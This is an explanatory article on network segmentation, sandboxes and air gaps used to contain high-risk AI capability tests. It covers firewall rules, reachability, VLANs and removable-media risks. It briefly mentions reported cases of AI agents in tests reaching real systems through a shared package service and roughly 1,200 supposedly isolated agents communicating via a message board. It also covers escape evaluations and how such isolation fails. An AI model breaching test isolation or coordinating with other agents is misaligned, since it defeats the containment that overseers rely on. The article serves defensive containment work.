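# Network segmentation and air gaps for testing high-risk AI models

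## Networks, sandboxes and the reasons for isolating AI tests

Network segmentation divides a computer network into segments and restricts the traffic between them. A machine in one segment can reach a machine in another only through a control point, where rules determine what may pass. An air gap removes the connection altogether, so data crosses only when a person moves it. Neither idea comes from AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2012) recommended segmentation to ordinary organisations as a defence against intruders who get in through email and the web. Its guidance distinguishes partitioning the network from enforcing rules about which machines and services may communicate, although the word "segmentation" usually covers both.

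AI developers and government institutes depend on these techniques because of how they now test models. To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, a tester has the model write commands and a computer run them, often with nobody approving each step. If that computer has an open internet connection, the test can affect real systems, as happened in several tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in the summer of 2026. The isolation boundary is the line between a test environment and everything it must not reach, and the controls that enforce it.

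### How machines on a network reach one another

Every machine on a network has a numerical IP (Internet Protocol) address, such as 192.0.2.1. Machines send data in small packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and its destination. Routers, which join networks, read the destination and forward the packet towards it, using a table that lists the next step for each range of addresses. If no router has a route to the destination, the packet never arrives. One machine may run many services, so a packet also carries a port number, which identifies the service it is meant for. Web servers normally use ports 80 and 443.

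People and programs mostly use names such as example.com rather than numerical addresses. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes the DNS as the system that translates a domain name into an IP address. A machine sends the name to a DNS server and receives the address before it opens a connection. The query is itself traffic, and the server may forward it to others far outside the local network. Rose and colleagues therefore advise organisations to secure the DNS so that it does not become a way around their other controls. Anyone building an isolated environment has to decide how to handle name lookups, because blocking web pages does not block them.

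A firewall compares each attempted connection with a list of rules and passes or drops it. A rule typically specifies a source, a destination, a port and a direction. The direction is inbound for traffic entering an environment and outbound, which security texts call egress, for traffic leaving it. A rule usually governs who may open a connection, and once the connection is open, data flows both ways. A machine that may only download files therefore still sends some data out in its requests for them.

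The strictest common arrangement is default deny, which blocks every connection not expressly allowed. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how this works on Hawk, the platform that METR, a research organisation, uses to evaluate advanced AI models. Each test environment starts with access only to a DNS server inside the cluster of machines and to the other parts of the same test run. Researchers have to name any outside website their task needs. The alternative is to block only listed connections, which works only if the list is complete.

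### Containers, virtual machines and sandboxes

Firewalls control traffic between machines, but many test runs share a single physical machine, so testers need barriers inside it too. The kernel, the core of an operating system, manages every program's access to memory, files and the network. METR's *Isolation Levels* notes that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. That code would also be able to use the machine's network connections, so host and network isolation must be designed together.

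A container is a restricted process environment that shares its host's kernel. NIST (2017) describes containers as operating-system virtualisation combined with the packaging of application software. Each program is packaged with the libraries it needs, and the kernel keeps it apart from other programs. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor is the software that creates it and separates it from the host. *Isolation layers*, from the container software company Docker, uses this difference to explain why the company's product for AI coding agents places each agent in a small virtual machine (a "microVM") instead of an ordinary container. gVisor is an intermediate option that imitates a kernel, so that requests from the code under test reach the imitation instead of the host's kernel.

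Stronger separation can limit the hardware available to a test. None of METR's hardened environments can give a test access to a graphics processor, the kind of chip on which most AI work runs, so a test that needs one has to use an ordinary container, which the researcher must explicitly permit. A strong hypervisor is also not enough on its own. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that the hypervisor and gVisor had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a filter for outbound traffic that its own engineers had written. Those were commercial products with their safeguards on, so the evidence applies only loosely to capability tests, but it suggests that reviewers should look hardest at the newest and least-used component.

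A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a model's commands run. Engineers may build one from containers or virtual machines. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that in systems security a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and resources, while AI researchers also apply the term to simulators, digital replicas of physical equipment and supervised trials. A reader told only that a test took place "in a sandbox" therefore learns very little about its network. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a more useful description along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the environment protects the host machine, and which external systems the model can contact. A sandbox can score well on one axis and badly on another. For example, a virtual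 machine with open internet access may be very hard to break out of, but a model inside it can reach external systems without breaking out.

### How testers run an AI agent

On its own, a language model only turns input into output. It runs on servers that hold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. To turn the model into an agent, testers add a program, often called a runner or harness, that passes messages between the model and a set of tools.

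In a typical test of hacking ability, the runner sends the model a task, such as finding a hidden piece of text on a simulated company network. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a page or use a program. The runner passes this request to the sandbox to execute, then returns the result to the model, which makes its next tool call. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. A scoring program then checks the outcome.

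The runner therefore sits between two sets of machines. UK AISI built its open-source testing framework, Inspect, on this separation, so Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. METR describes the runner as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The runner holds a short-lived credential for calling the model. The sandbox holds neither a key to the model nor the address of the gateway that leads to it, so code in the sandbox has no key to steal.

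Testers can isolate the sandbox, the model's servers, or both. They usually isolate the sandbox when they are worried about what the agent might do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after that year's incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to run cyber evaluations by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model, and testers must keep the API keys outside the sandbox. METR's sandboxes do not need even this connection, since the runner makes every call to the model. The choice of design depends largely on where testers run the program that carries messages between the model and the sandbox. In Claude Cowork, a desktop product, Anthropic first ran everything inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever that machine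 failed to start. The company then moved the message-carrying program outside, kept code execution inside, and judged the effect on security to be minimal.

Isolating the model's servers protects the weights. Anthropic reports that it has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Isolating both the servers and the sandbox is harder for anyone but the developer. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Inspect, provides for air-gapped machines. Testers download the necessary software in advance, and the framework checks that it is present before any test begins. But an institute that uses a model through the developer's API needs a live connection to the developer, so its runner must be online even if the sandbox is completely closed off. An air gap around the whole test has to enclose the weights, so the tester must be the developer, have received the weights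 from the developer, or be testing a model whose weights are public.

Because of this split, both organisations warn against assuming that turning off a container's network isolates the whole evaluation. UK AISI notes that this restricts only the processes in that container. Tools that run as part of the evaluation program keep that program's connections. Some model providers also offer web search or code execution on their own servers, which the tester's network rules don't control. METR advises researchers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

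### Why safeguards are often off during these tests

Companies release their models with safeguards. Anthropic's include classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block activities such as writing malware. Tests of dangerous capabilities often leave these safeguards out. In July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run an internal test without its production classifiers to estimate the most its models could do. In August, OpenAI (2026) explained that evaluations by outside partners also use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability.

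There is good reason to run these tests with the classifiers off. A blocked request shows that the classifier works, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed the classifier or stole the weights and ran the model without one. However, turning the classifiers off removes a layer of protection while the model's task is to attack computers. Anthropic adds that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten thousand runs is above 99.99 per cent. The isolation boundary therefore has to hold against even the model's rarest behaviour, which a few trial runs are unlikely to reveal.

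### Three aims, and the traffic each concerns

Testers keep a model from affecting outside systems by controlling outbound traffic from the sandbox, both to the internet and to their own network. UK AISI names accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern, though it also runs evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape. METR's main platform always blocks sandboxes from reaching the organisation's cloud infrastructure, including the internal services that issue credentials to machines, whatever an individual task requests. Such rules don't control what an agent does within the systems it can reach, so for high-risk runs METR recommends that a person also review tool calls as they happen.

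An outsider who wants to steal a model's weights, or a hazardous result such as a working attack on an unfixed software flaw, must get in through an inbound connection or a stolen account and then get the data out. Besides blocking outbound traffic, Anthropic therefore reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. The outbound block helps against both intruders and the company's own model, but preventing theft and containing a model are still separate aims. An agent built on public weights can do as much damage as any other, even though nobody needs to steal its weights. A model without tools cannot attack a server by itself, but its weights may be very valuable to a thief.

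The remaining aim is to keep test runs from influencing one another, which means controlling traffic between sandboxes within the tester's premises. If one agent can pass hints to another, the scores no longer measure what each could do alone. Singh and colleagues treat this kind of corruption of the test apparatus as a separate threat from harm to the outside world. Inspect gives every test item its own sandbox, and Hawk blocks traffic between the sandboxes of different items, but METR cautions that the sandboxes share one area of the cluster and that only the traffic rules keep them apart. Shared storage can undo the separation without any network traffic, so UK AISI has Inspect refuse, by default, to give a container write access to folders on the host. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests, all meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated through a message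 board.

The general question is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. Lampson noted that forbidding it to call any other program would be enough, but "quite impractical", and proposed a weaker rule that any program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. The same rule applies to every DNS server and software store that a modern sandbox may use.

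## How network segmentation limits which machines can communicate

Dividing a network into parts limits which machines can communicate only if rules also restrict traffic between the parts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing network segmentation and segregation* (2012) therefore uses "segmentation" for the partitioning and "segregation" for the rules about who may communicate. If an organisation has ten segments but its router forwards everything between them, it has segmentation without segregation, and an intruder on one machine can still reach all the others. An organisation can also enforce segregation on an undivided network by putting a firewall on every machine.

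The Centre, which is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, wants the rules to follow least privilege. If a machine doesn't need to communicate with another, the rules should forbid the connection, and if it needs only one port, they should allow only that port. In one of the guidance's two examples, an organisation listed its most important machines, worked out which connections each of them needed and closed the rest. It let connections start only from a more trusted zone to a less trusted one, except for people using applications. The other organisation had sensitive data across most of its network and could not afford to segregate it all, so it isolated its riskiest programs, such as web browsers and email clients.

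AI testers mostly follow the second example because the sandbox is the risky part. They can also use the first example's direction rule, since a testing program such as Inspect already sends commands into the sandbox from outside.

### One connection attempt, step by step

Suppose a model runs a command on a sandbox machine at 10.0.4.7 to download a software library from a package mirror (an internal copy of public software libraries) at 10.0.9.5. The sandbox machine first checks whether the mirror's address is in its own subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses such as 10.0.4.0 to 10.0.4.255. If it were, the data would travel directly through a switch, the device that links machines on a local network, without reaching a router or central firewall, so rules enforced at the edge of the segment would not affect it.

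The mirror's address is outside the block, so the sandbox machine sends its packet to a router. This can happen even when both machines plug into the same switch, because engineers can split one switch into several virtual local area networks, or VLANs. The switch tracks which VLAN each piece of data belongs to and delivers it only within that VLAN. Engineers usually give each VLAN its own subnet, so traffic between VLANs has to go through a router.

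The router looks for a route to the mirror's subnet. If it has none, the attempt ends there. Otherwise the packet goes on to a firewall, which may be part of the same device. Firewalls commonly read their rules from the top and apply the first one that matches. A small rule set for this environment might look like this:

| Order | Source | Destination | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbox segment | Package mirror | 443 | Allow |
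| 2 | Testing program | Sandbox segment | 22 | Allow |
| 3 | Any | Any | Any | Block and log |

The packet matches the first rule, so the firewall lets it through and adds the connection to its list of open connections. When the mirror replies, the firewall finds the connection in that list and lets the reply through, although no rule allows the mirror to open a connection to the sandbox. If the command had tried to reach a database in another segment, only the last rule, the default deny, would have matched. The firewall would have dropped the packet and logged it, and the attempt would have timed out.

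The order of the rules matters. If an engineer adds a broad rule at the top that lets the sandbox segment reach any destination, the last rule no longer applies to the sandbox, even though an auditor can still see it.

Default deny also makes the log more useful. When the rules list all the traffic that should occur, each blocked attempt is something nobody planned for. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives easier detection as a reason to prefer lists of approved traffic. The firewall can still fail, or someone can change its settings by mistake. The Centre's *Guidelines for networking*, a chapter of Australia's Information Security Manual, calls for a separate detection system just inside the outermost firewall to raise an alert on any traffic that breaks the firewall's rules.

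### When a VLAN is enough

VLANs are cheap because engineers can create them by changing settings, without laying new cables. But a fault in a switch can affect every VLAN that uses it, and one wrong setting can connect VLANs that were meant to be separate.

The current edition of the manual, from September 2026, allows VLANs for dividing networks in the same security domain, meaning networks with the same security requirements. It rules them out between networks in different security domains, and between an organisation's own networks and public network infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's reason is that a data leak between two networks in the same domain does less harm than a leak to a network of another classification or to the public. An organisation may still accept the risk and use VLANs between domains, for example between two at the same classification. In that case,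 the VLANs must not share a trunk (a link that carries several VLANs at once), each must end at its own physical network socket, and staff must manage the equipment from the most trusted domain.

AI testers need to decide which systems count as one domain. A sandbox in which a model without safeguards runs attack commands has very different security requirements from the tester's payroll server. By the manual's standard, a VLAN alone should not separate the sandbox from either the payroll server or the internet. A VLAN seems reasonable between two sandboxes that run similar tests, because a leak there could spoil a score but would not put an outside system at risk.

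### Lateral movement

Lateral movement is the spread of an intruder from one machine to others on the same network. Intruders usually start on an ordinary user's computer, which holds little of value, and look for a way to reach something more sensitive. In a flat network, one with no internal divisions, a single intrusion can give them widespread access.

The standard example is a 2013 breach at an American retailer, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes in *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024). Several stores had given a heating and air-conditioning contractor access to the corporate network to monitor temperatures and energy use. Criminals obtained the contractor's login details, moved through the network to the payment terminals and stole data on about 40 million cards. The contractor had no need to reach the payment systems,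 and the NSA concludes that segmentation and access control would probably have limited the damage, though this is a judgement about what would have happened in a single case.

Segmentation limits lateral movement mainly by reducing the number of machines an intruder can contact directly from the first machine they compromise. It also forces wider movement through control points, which log it, and lets defenders cut off one segment without shutting down the rest. It does not fix flaws in the machines themselves.

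In AI testing, the tester gives the agent a machine on the network and often asks it to attack others. Designers of a test network therefore have to assume that an intrusion has already happened, whereas defenders of an office network can put much of their effort into preventing the first one.

### Microsegmentation and zero trust

A conventional segment may contain every server in a data centre, all able to contact one another. Microsegmentation draws the boundary around a single workload, such as one application and the machines it needs, and bases the rules on identity as well as address. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats microsegmentation as one part of zero trust, an approach in which no machine is trusted because of its place on the network. Designers assume that intruders are already inside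 and deny connections by default instead of allowing them.

CISA describes six steps in deciding whether to allow a connection. A user or program requests a resource through a policy enforcement point, the component that can open or close the connection. The enforcement point passes the request to a policy decision point, along with information about the requester and often about the device and connection. The decision point applies its rules. It may also consult other sources, such as the health of the device, recent logs or reports of current threats. It records its decision and sends it back, and the enforcement point grants or refuses access. An employee might get different access when using a known device during working hours than when using an unknown device abroad at night. The system can also check during a session whether access is still necessary. In a test environment, such a rule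 could let a sandbox use the package mirror only while its own test run is active.

Engineers can enforce segmentation in network devices, on each machine, in the software that manages containers or virtual machines, or in a cloud provider's controls. Using network devices lets an organisation reuse its existing equipment, but they may show little about which user or program opened a connection. Software on each machine can identify the user or program more easily, but the organisation has to install and maintain it on every machine. In a sandbox for AI testing, that software would also run on the same machine as the model's commands, which could affect it more easily than they could affect controls outside the sandbox.

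Rules based on identity may also be weaker than they appear. In *Breaking Ambient Trust*, Bajaber, Ji and Gao (2026) describe a firewall that lets only an administrator's machine reach a sensitive server. Any program on that machine gets the same permission, even one an intruder controls, because the firewall checks addresses and ports and cannot distinguish between programs. They call this ambient trust. They argue that even newer products, which let administrators write rules about users and roles, enforce them as rules about addresses. Their experimental system, NetZone, gives each program a credential that lists the machines it may contact, and the credential follows the user's activity from one machine to the next. In their tests, this check added about 140 nanoseconds in the network. This matters for AI testing because many runs may share one physical machine, and a firewall that recognises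 only that machine's address will treat them all alike.

Microsegmentation can involve too many rules to maintain by hand, so organisations often manage them from one server. The NSA warns that this server can become a priority target, since whoever controls it can change the boundaries between segments. Microsegmentation also takes considerable work. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the US defence department's zero trust programme into 152 activities over five phases. A small testing team would need only a few of these, but CISA acknowledges that fine-grained segments are challenging to develop, deploy and maintain. Coarse segments are easier to manage but need more monitoring to compensate.

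### Indirect paths

In a flat network of 200 machines, each machine can open a connection to the 199 others. That makes 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible connections, counting A to B separately from B to A. Dividing the network into ten closed segments of 20 machines limits each machine to the 19 others in its segment. This leaves 200 × 19 = 3,800 possible connections, a reduction of more than 90 per cent.

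Dube (2026) proposes this percentage as a general measure in *How segmented is my network?*, defining "segmentedness" as the share of machine pairs that policy forbids from communicating directly. The flat network scores 0 and the divided one 90.5 per cent.

Adding one package mirror that every segment can reach, and that can itself reach the internet, barely changes segmentedness, which falls from 90.5 to 89.6 per cent. But every machine is now two steps from the internet, whereas before none had any path to it. Such a mirror is a natural addition, since the sandboxes need software and the mirror has to get it from somewhere. No single rule lets a sandbox reach the internet, so an engineer who read the rules one at a time might conclude that the sandboxes were isolated. The check therefore has to cover indirect paths. In one of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI had given the test environment no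 direct internet access, and a shared package service became the indirect path.

Reachability is the transitive closure of the allowed connections, meaning that machine A can reach machine B if a chain of allowed connections, of any length, leads from A to B. To compute it, an engineer lists everything one machine may contact, adds everything those machines may contact, and continues until the list stops growing. In the ten closed segments, the closure contains the same 3,800 pairs as the direct rules because no chain leads out of a segment. Once the mirror is added, every sandbox's list also includes the mirror and the internet.

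If an arrow from A to B means that A may open a connection to B, the mirror does not link the segments, because it cannot open connections to the sandboxes. But data flows both ways once a connection is open, so one sandbox might leave something on the mirror and a sandbox in another segment might collect it. If the arrows stand for possible flows of data, all 39,800 pairs are therefore linked again, in at most two steps. The first definition is enough for a tester who worries about attacks on other machines, but one who worries about runs passing hints to one another needs the second.

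Reachability sets an upper limit on which machines can communicate. Traffic could follow these paths only if the mirror relayed it, either because its designers let it fetch whatever a sandbox requests or because it has a flaw. A well-built mirror might never do so. The calculation is still useful because it shows which machines the isolation depends on and which changes would help most. Removing the mirror's internet connection would cut all 200 paths, while blocking all 3,800 connections inside the segments would cut none.

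Dube says that his measure leaves out movement in several steps and does not cover internet connectivity. He wanted a single number that is easy to interpret and estimate. Testing 97 randomly chosen pairs is enough to estimate the share to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, in a network of any size. This would be a good way to notice that a network's rules are becoming looser overall, but it is unlikely to find a single wrong connection. In the example, the 201 machines form 20,100 unordered pairs, so a sample of 97 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including any particular one.

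### Measurements of the benefit

There is only a little measured evidence outside vendors' surveys. Dube's review includes *Network segmentation security with the implementation of threats*, in which Bredesen and Mujeye (2025) ran a simulated attack on a flat network and on a segmented one. Lateral movement succeeded less often when firewalls separated the zones. This result supports the basic mechanism, but the study compares only two designs and provides little evidence about partly segmented networks, which are the most common kind.

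In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) used the configurations of two real organisations to compare each network under its microsegmentation rules with the same network under a single rule that allowed all internal traffic.

| | University | Life-care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Allowed connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
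| Allowed connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in allowed connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in reachability (transitive closure) | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Microsegmentation removed about 95 per cent of the direct connections at the university, but chains of connections still linked about 94 per cent of the pairs of machines, much as in the example with the mirror. Where a path existed, it took slightly more than two steps on average and never more than three. Basta and colleagues traced the best-connected machines to common management services, such as the staff directory, backups, clock synchronisation and DNS. They attribute the university's smaller improvement to its having more of these services than the life-care organisation.

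The researchers also modelled the routes an attacker might take through the university's network, using a scan of the flaws in its machines. Segmentation cut the number of shortest attack routes from about 1.6 million to 3,455 and doubled their average length from five steps to ten. But 265 of the 359 two-step routes, the shortest of all, remained. The estimated risk to individual machines fell by only about 20 per cent on average, because segmentation left all the flaws in place.

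How much segmentation protects a network depends on the attacker. One who tries a few routes and gives up will probably fail far more often on the segmented network. An AI agent that testers run thousands of times, on tasks that reward persistence, has many more chances to find one of the remaining routes. For high-risk AI tests, the small fall in reachability therefore seems a better guide to protection than the large fall in direct connections.

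Even these results warrant caution. The flat networks were a modelling assumption, and real networks usually have some internal restrictions, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of microsegmentation. Nobody attacked either network. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation. Studies of what happens to organisations after they segment their networks are even scarcer. In a second paper, Dube cites a recent survey of the field that found a lack of them.

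### Why segmentation weakens in practice

Firewall rule sets grow as an organisation adds machines and services. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, Wool (2009) checked 84 corporate rule sets from 2003 to 2005 for 36 kinds of error. More complex rule sets had more errors for both manufacturers he studied, and newer software made no clear difference. For one manufacturer, he measured complexity by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections on the firewall, then adding the number of machines and groups named in the rules. Segmentation tends to raise this figure by adding connections. A firewall with 100 rules, 500 machines and groups, and three connections scores 800. With twelve connections, it scores 1,700.

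The most common error in Wool's sample was letting too many machines send email directly to the outside. More than 80 per cent of the firewalls allowed this from over 256 addresses, though in a large company only the mail servers should do it. The data are old and came from customers of a firewall-analysis product, some of whom may have bought it because their rules were already hard to manage. The exact percentages probably do not apply today. The link between the size of a rule set and its errors more likely still holds, since people still find long rule sets hard to check.

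*Why network segmentation projects fail* (Dube, 2026) reports a survey of 400 American network security practitioners, all of whom had experienced a segmentation project that failed in some way. Half blamed nearly every problem listed, from unclear goals to immature tools. Smaller groups blamed fewer problems. In a group of 34, more than half blamed the manual work of writing and maintaining rules, and the same share blamed fear of causing outages. In a group of 31, all said the project had grown beyond its original scope, and 94 per cent said they had not known enough about which machines they had. These answers are recollections, and without successful projects for comparison they cannot show which problems cause failure. Dube also works for Cisco, which sells segmentation products. Still, the answers are consistent with how segmentation rules work, since an engineer who does not know what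 a machine needs to contact must either guess, and risk breaking it, or allow too much.

CISA suggests trying new rules first in a permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them, so that engineers can find connections they missed before anything stops working. This is sensible in an office, but permissive mode provides no isolation, so in a high-risk test this work should be done with harmless programs before testers connect a model.

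A few exceptions can open many indirect paths between segments. In the ten closed segments from the earlier example, suppose an engineer lets one machine in the first segment contact one machine in the second. This adds one direct connection but 400 pairs to the closure, because each of the 20 machines in the first segment now has a path to each of the 20 in the second. Ten such exceptions, linking the segments in a ring, restore all 39,800 pairs, while the number of direct connections rises only from 3,800 to 3,810. Organisations have ordinary reasons for such exceptions. In one of CISA's examples, an organisation moved all access to its internal applications behind a central enforcement point and then closed the direct routes, except potentially for old systems that still needed them.

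Shared services are harder to avoid, because machines in every segment need to look up names, set their clocks and install software. An organisation can run separate copies for separate segments, but it then has more machines to maintain. At the life-care organisation, three applications shared one database. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends at least separating the systems that administer critical servers from those that administer ordinary ones. In September 2026 it added a control that lets staff reach the management interfaces of equipment only from a dedicated network, cut off from the wider network and the internet. Where a shared service has to stay, CISA's general advice on segmentation applies, which is to work out how an adversary could use the service to bypass the boundary and to monitor any route that cannot be closed.

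## What an air gap is and what it does not stop

Segmentation leaves networks connected and uses rules to limit what passes between them, while an air gap removes the connection. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Wilson, 2022) quotes NIST's glossary, which requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that any logical connection between them not be automated, so data moves only when a person moves it. The standard example is someone carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room.

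Two machines are air-gapped only if they have no physical connection and no automatic transfer of data between them. If a robot moved storage tapes from one to the other, they would not be air-gapped, because the transfer would be automatic. They would also not be air-gapped if a cable connected them, even if a clerk had to approve every file sent along it.

Organisations can use the term "air gap" differently. NIST's *Glossary* collects entries from many publications, and NIST warns readers not to treat them as official or preferred definitions. iTnews reported in *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that an official named Hutchison was asked whether the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on isolating critical systems meant full air gapping. Hutchison replied, "Yes, segmentation," and described being able to disconnect completely from outside networks. A system that operators can disconnect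 in an emergency remains connected to outside networks until they disconnect it.

### Why some practitioners want wireless links named

Wilson, who works for the browser maker Mozilla, was writing to the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on security rules. Certificate authorities issue the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. All of an authority's certificates depend on its root key, so a thief with the key could make fake websites pass that check. The Forum therefore had to decide exactly what it meant by an air-gapped machine.

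Wilson called the NIST definition antiquated because it covers physical connections but not wireless ones. A computer with no cable attached can still join a Wi-Fi network. He proposed several new wordings, including one that added "or wirelessly" to the existing text and another that required the absence of any "electrical or wireless connection". Fuentes (2022) objected in the same discussion that staff would breach a ban on electrical connections whenever they plugged in a machine to use it.

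Josefowitz (2022), of the browser maker Opera, thought that crossing an air gap should require physical manipulation that leaves evidence, such as a cable where there should be none. He worried that readers would think it was enough to turn off wireless in the settings. The radio would still be in the machine, and software with enough control could turn it back on. In AI testing, the machine runs commands that a model wrote, so testers should remove the radio because the model may be able to turn it on.

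The CA/Browser Forum's current *Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) defines air-gapped as "Physically and logically separated, disconnected, and isolated from all other Systems." The definition does not mention wireless links, but a working one would clearly violate it. Taken literally, it also rules out any group of connected machines, which a large AI model needs to run. An earlier proposal, *Definitions of Air Gapped and Offline Systems* (Tim, 2017), would have an organisation first identify a security perimeter. A system would then count as air-gapped if it had no physical connection to anything outside the perimeter and nobody could access it from outside. This definition suits AI testing better because it allows a cluster of machines and requires the tester to state where the perimeter is.

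### Four arrangements compared

People apply the term "air gap" to arrangements that would fail in very different ways.

| Arrangement | What would have to go wrong for data to leave | Meets the NIST definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalled segment | A wrong or altered rule, a flaw in the firewall, or an indirect path through an allowed service | No, because a physical connection remains and traffic crosses it automatically |
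| "Logical" air gap | An altered setting, a flaw in the software that separates the systems, or misuse of an administrator's account that controls both sides | No, because the systems still share equipment or cabling |
| Disconnected cloud region | Someone connects the region to another network or carries data out | Yes, unless an automatic transfer service links it to another network |
| Physically separate site | Someone carries data out, installs a link or brings in a wireless device | Yes |

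The term "logical air gap" causes the most confusion. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and describes the last two as easier to keep up to date but less robust. The term may have broadened partly because companies also use air gaps to protect backups. TechTarget's *air gapping* gives the example of a backup that survives a ransomware attack because it is separate from the infected network. The main requirement for a backup is that an intruder cannot alter it. A tester containing a model also has to stop data from leaving, and separation that exists only in software is less suitable for this.

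Tech Field Day's podcast episode *Virtual Networks are Air Gapped* starts from the premise that virtual separation is as much an air gap as physical separation. This is partly right, because a carefully maintained virtual network could well leak less than a physical gap that staff routinely ignore. But a single change of settings can rejoin two virtual networks with no visible sign to anyone in the room. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's rule against using VLANs between different security domains reflects the same concern. The distance between machines matters much less than whether they share anything. Two machines in the same rack can meet the NIST definition if nothing connects them.

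A disconnected cloud region is a set of data-centre equipment that offers the usual cloud services without a link to the provider's public network. Google sells racks like this that run its AI models on the customer's premises. Google says customers can manage them without connecting to Google Cloud or the internet, and that it built them to stay disconnected permanently. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes the region it opened in 2014 for top-secret US government work as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified use.

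Whether such a region meets the definition depends on how data gets in and out. AWS's *sample architectures* describes a service called Diode that moves files and compiled code from one cloud security domain to another. Diode served only the US government as of AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020). If a service like this links a region to another network, the transfer is automatic, so the two are not air-gapped under NIST's definition. The link may still be tightly controlled, but its safety depends on the equipment and software that inspect the traffic.

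Organisations have good reasons to automate data transfers. Mohseni (2025) reports in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization* that staff at the US Defense Information Systems Agency often had to burn CDs by hand to move data between unclassified and classified systems. The agency has now approved a faster process that uses a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway that inspects data as it passes. A system can therefore lose its air gap through an approved improvement while people still call it air-gapped.

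An unconnected rack in a shared room meets the definition of an air gap as well as a separate site does, but a separate site makes accidents less likely. Nobody can connect two buildings by plugging a cable into the wrong socket, and guards can check what people carry through the door.

### How an air gap differs from a firewall

A firewall's software can have flaws, its rules can be wrong, and anyone with the right credentials can change them, often remotely. An air gap avoids these problems because there is no connection for a firewall to filter. Connecting an air-gapped system to another network usually requires a visible change to the equipment.

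An air gap also removes indirect paths. Any chain of connections from one side to the other must include one that crosses the boundary, so without such a connection no chain exists, however many machines an intruder controls on either side. Segmentation rarely removes every crossing connection. In the university network that Basta and colleagues studied, chains still linked most pairs of machines.

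The CA/Browser Forum's rules let a certificate authority divide most of its infrastructure with firewalls and VLANs, but require it to put its root systems on physically separate networks from everything else. Physical separation is practical for root systems partly because staff can keep them switched off between the formal ceremonies at which they use them. An AI cluster that runs thousands of tests, by contrast, is in constant use, and people want to take far more data out of it.

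An air gap's protection can disappear all at once. Suppose a disconnected cluster has 200 machines that can all contact one another, and a technician plugs one into the office network for an afternoon to download a driver. The other 199 can now reach the office network through that machine. If the designers relied on the gap and put no barriers inside the cluster, nothing else will limit the damage.

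A firewall can also record what it blocks. If a program in a disconnected cluster tries to contact a website, the attempt fails, but nobody learns of it unless the cluster keeps its own logs. That attempt may be one of the most important results of an AI test. Firewalls and logging are therefore worth keeping inside an air-gapped environment, even though there is no outside connection to guard.

### What remains after disconnection

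Removable media are the most obvious remaining route, because the definition allows them. An isolated system needs software, and someone has to bring it in. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to download the product's software on a connected machine, carry it across on a portable drive and verify its checksum. A checksum is a short value computed from a file. It will almost certainly be different if the file has changed, so it can reveal damage or tampering on the way. It gives no protection if the software was already malicious when the supplier computed the checksum.

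Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack on an isolated system. It targeted the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. By most accounts it reached the plant on a removable drive, and it then damaged centrifuges. Its makers had built their instructions into the program, so they did not need a live connection to direct it.

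The operation took unusual skill and preparation, and most analysts attribute it to governments, so it is not evidence that air gaps often fail. But it shows that a determined attacker can get the people who cross a gap to carry something in unknowingly. Data can leave the same way. ProjectSauron, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2016 after about five years of activity, used USB drives to take data out of isolated computers. Such cases are weak evidence of the overall failure rate, because investigators publish the attacks they find and nobody can count the attacks that air gaps prevented.

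Supplies can also be compromised before they arrive. A server may contain altered low-level software, or a trusted supplier may unknowingly deliver a program that an intruder has modified. Disconnecting a system doesn't remove anything already on it, but makes it much harder for an outsider to send new instructions or collect data. In an AI test, the model's weights are also one of the supplies, and an air gap doesn't change how a model behaves if a third party has tampered with it.

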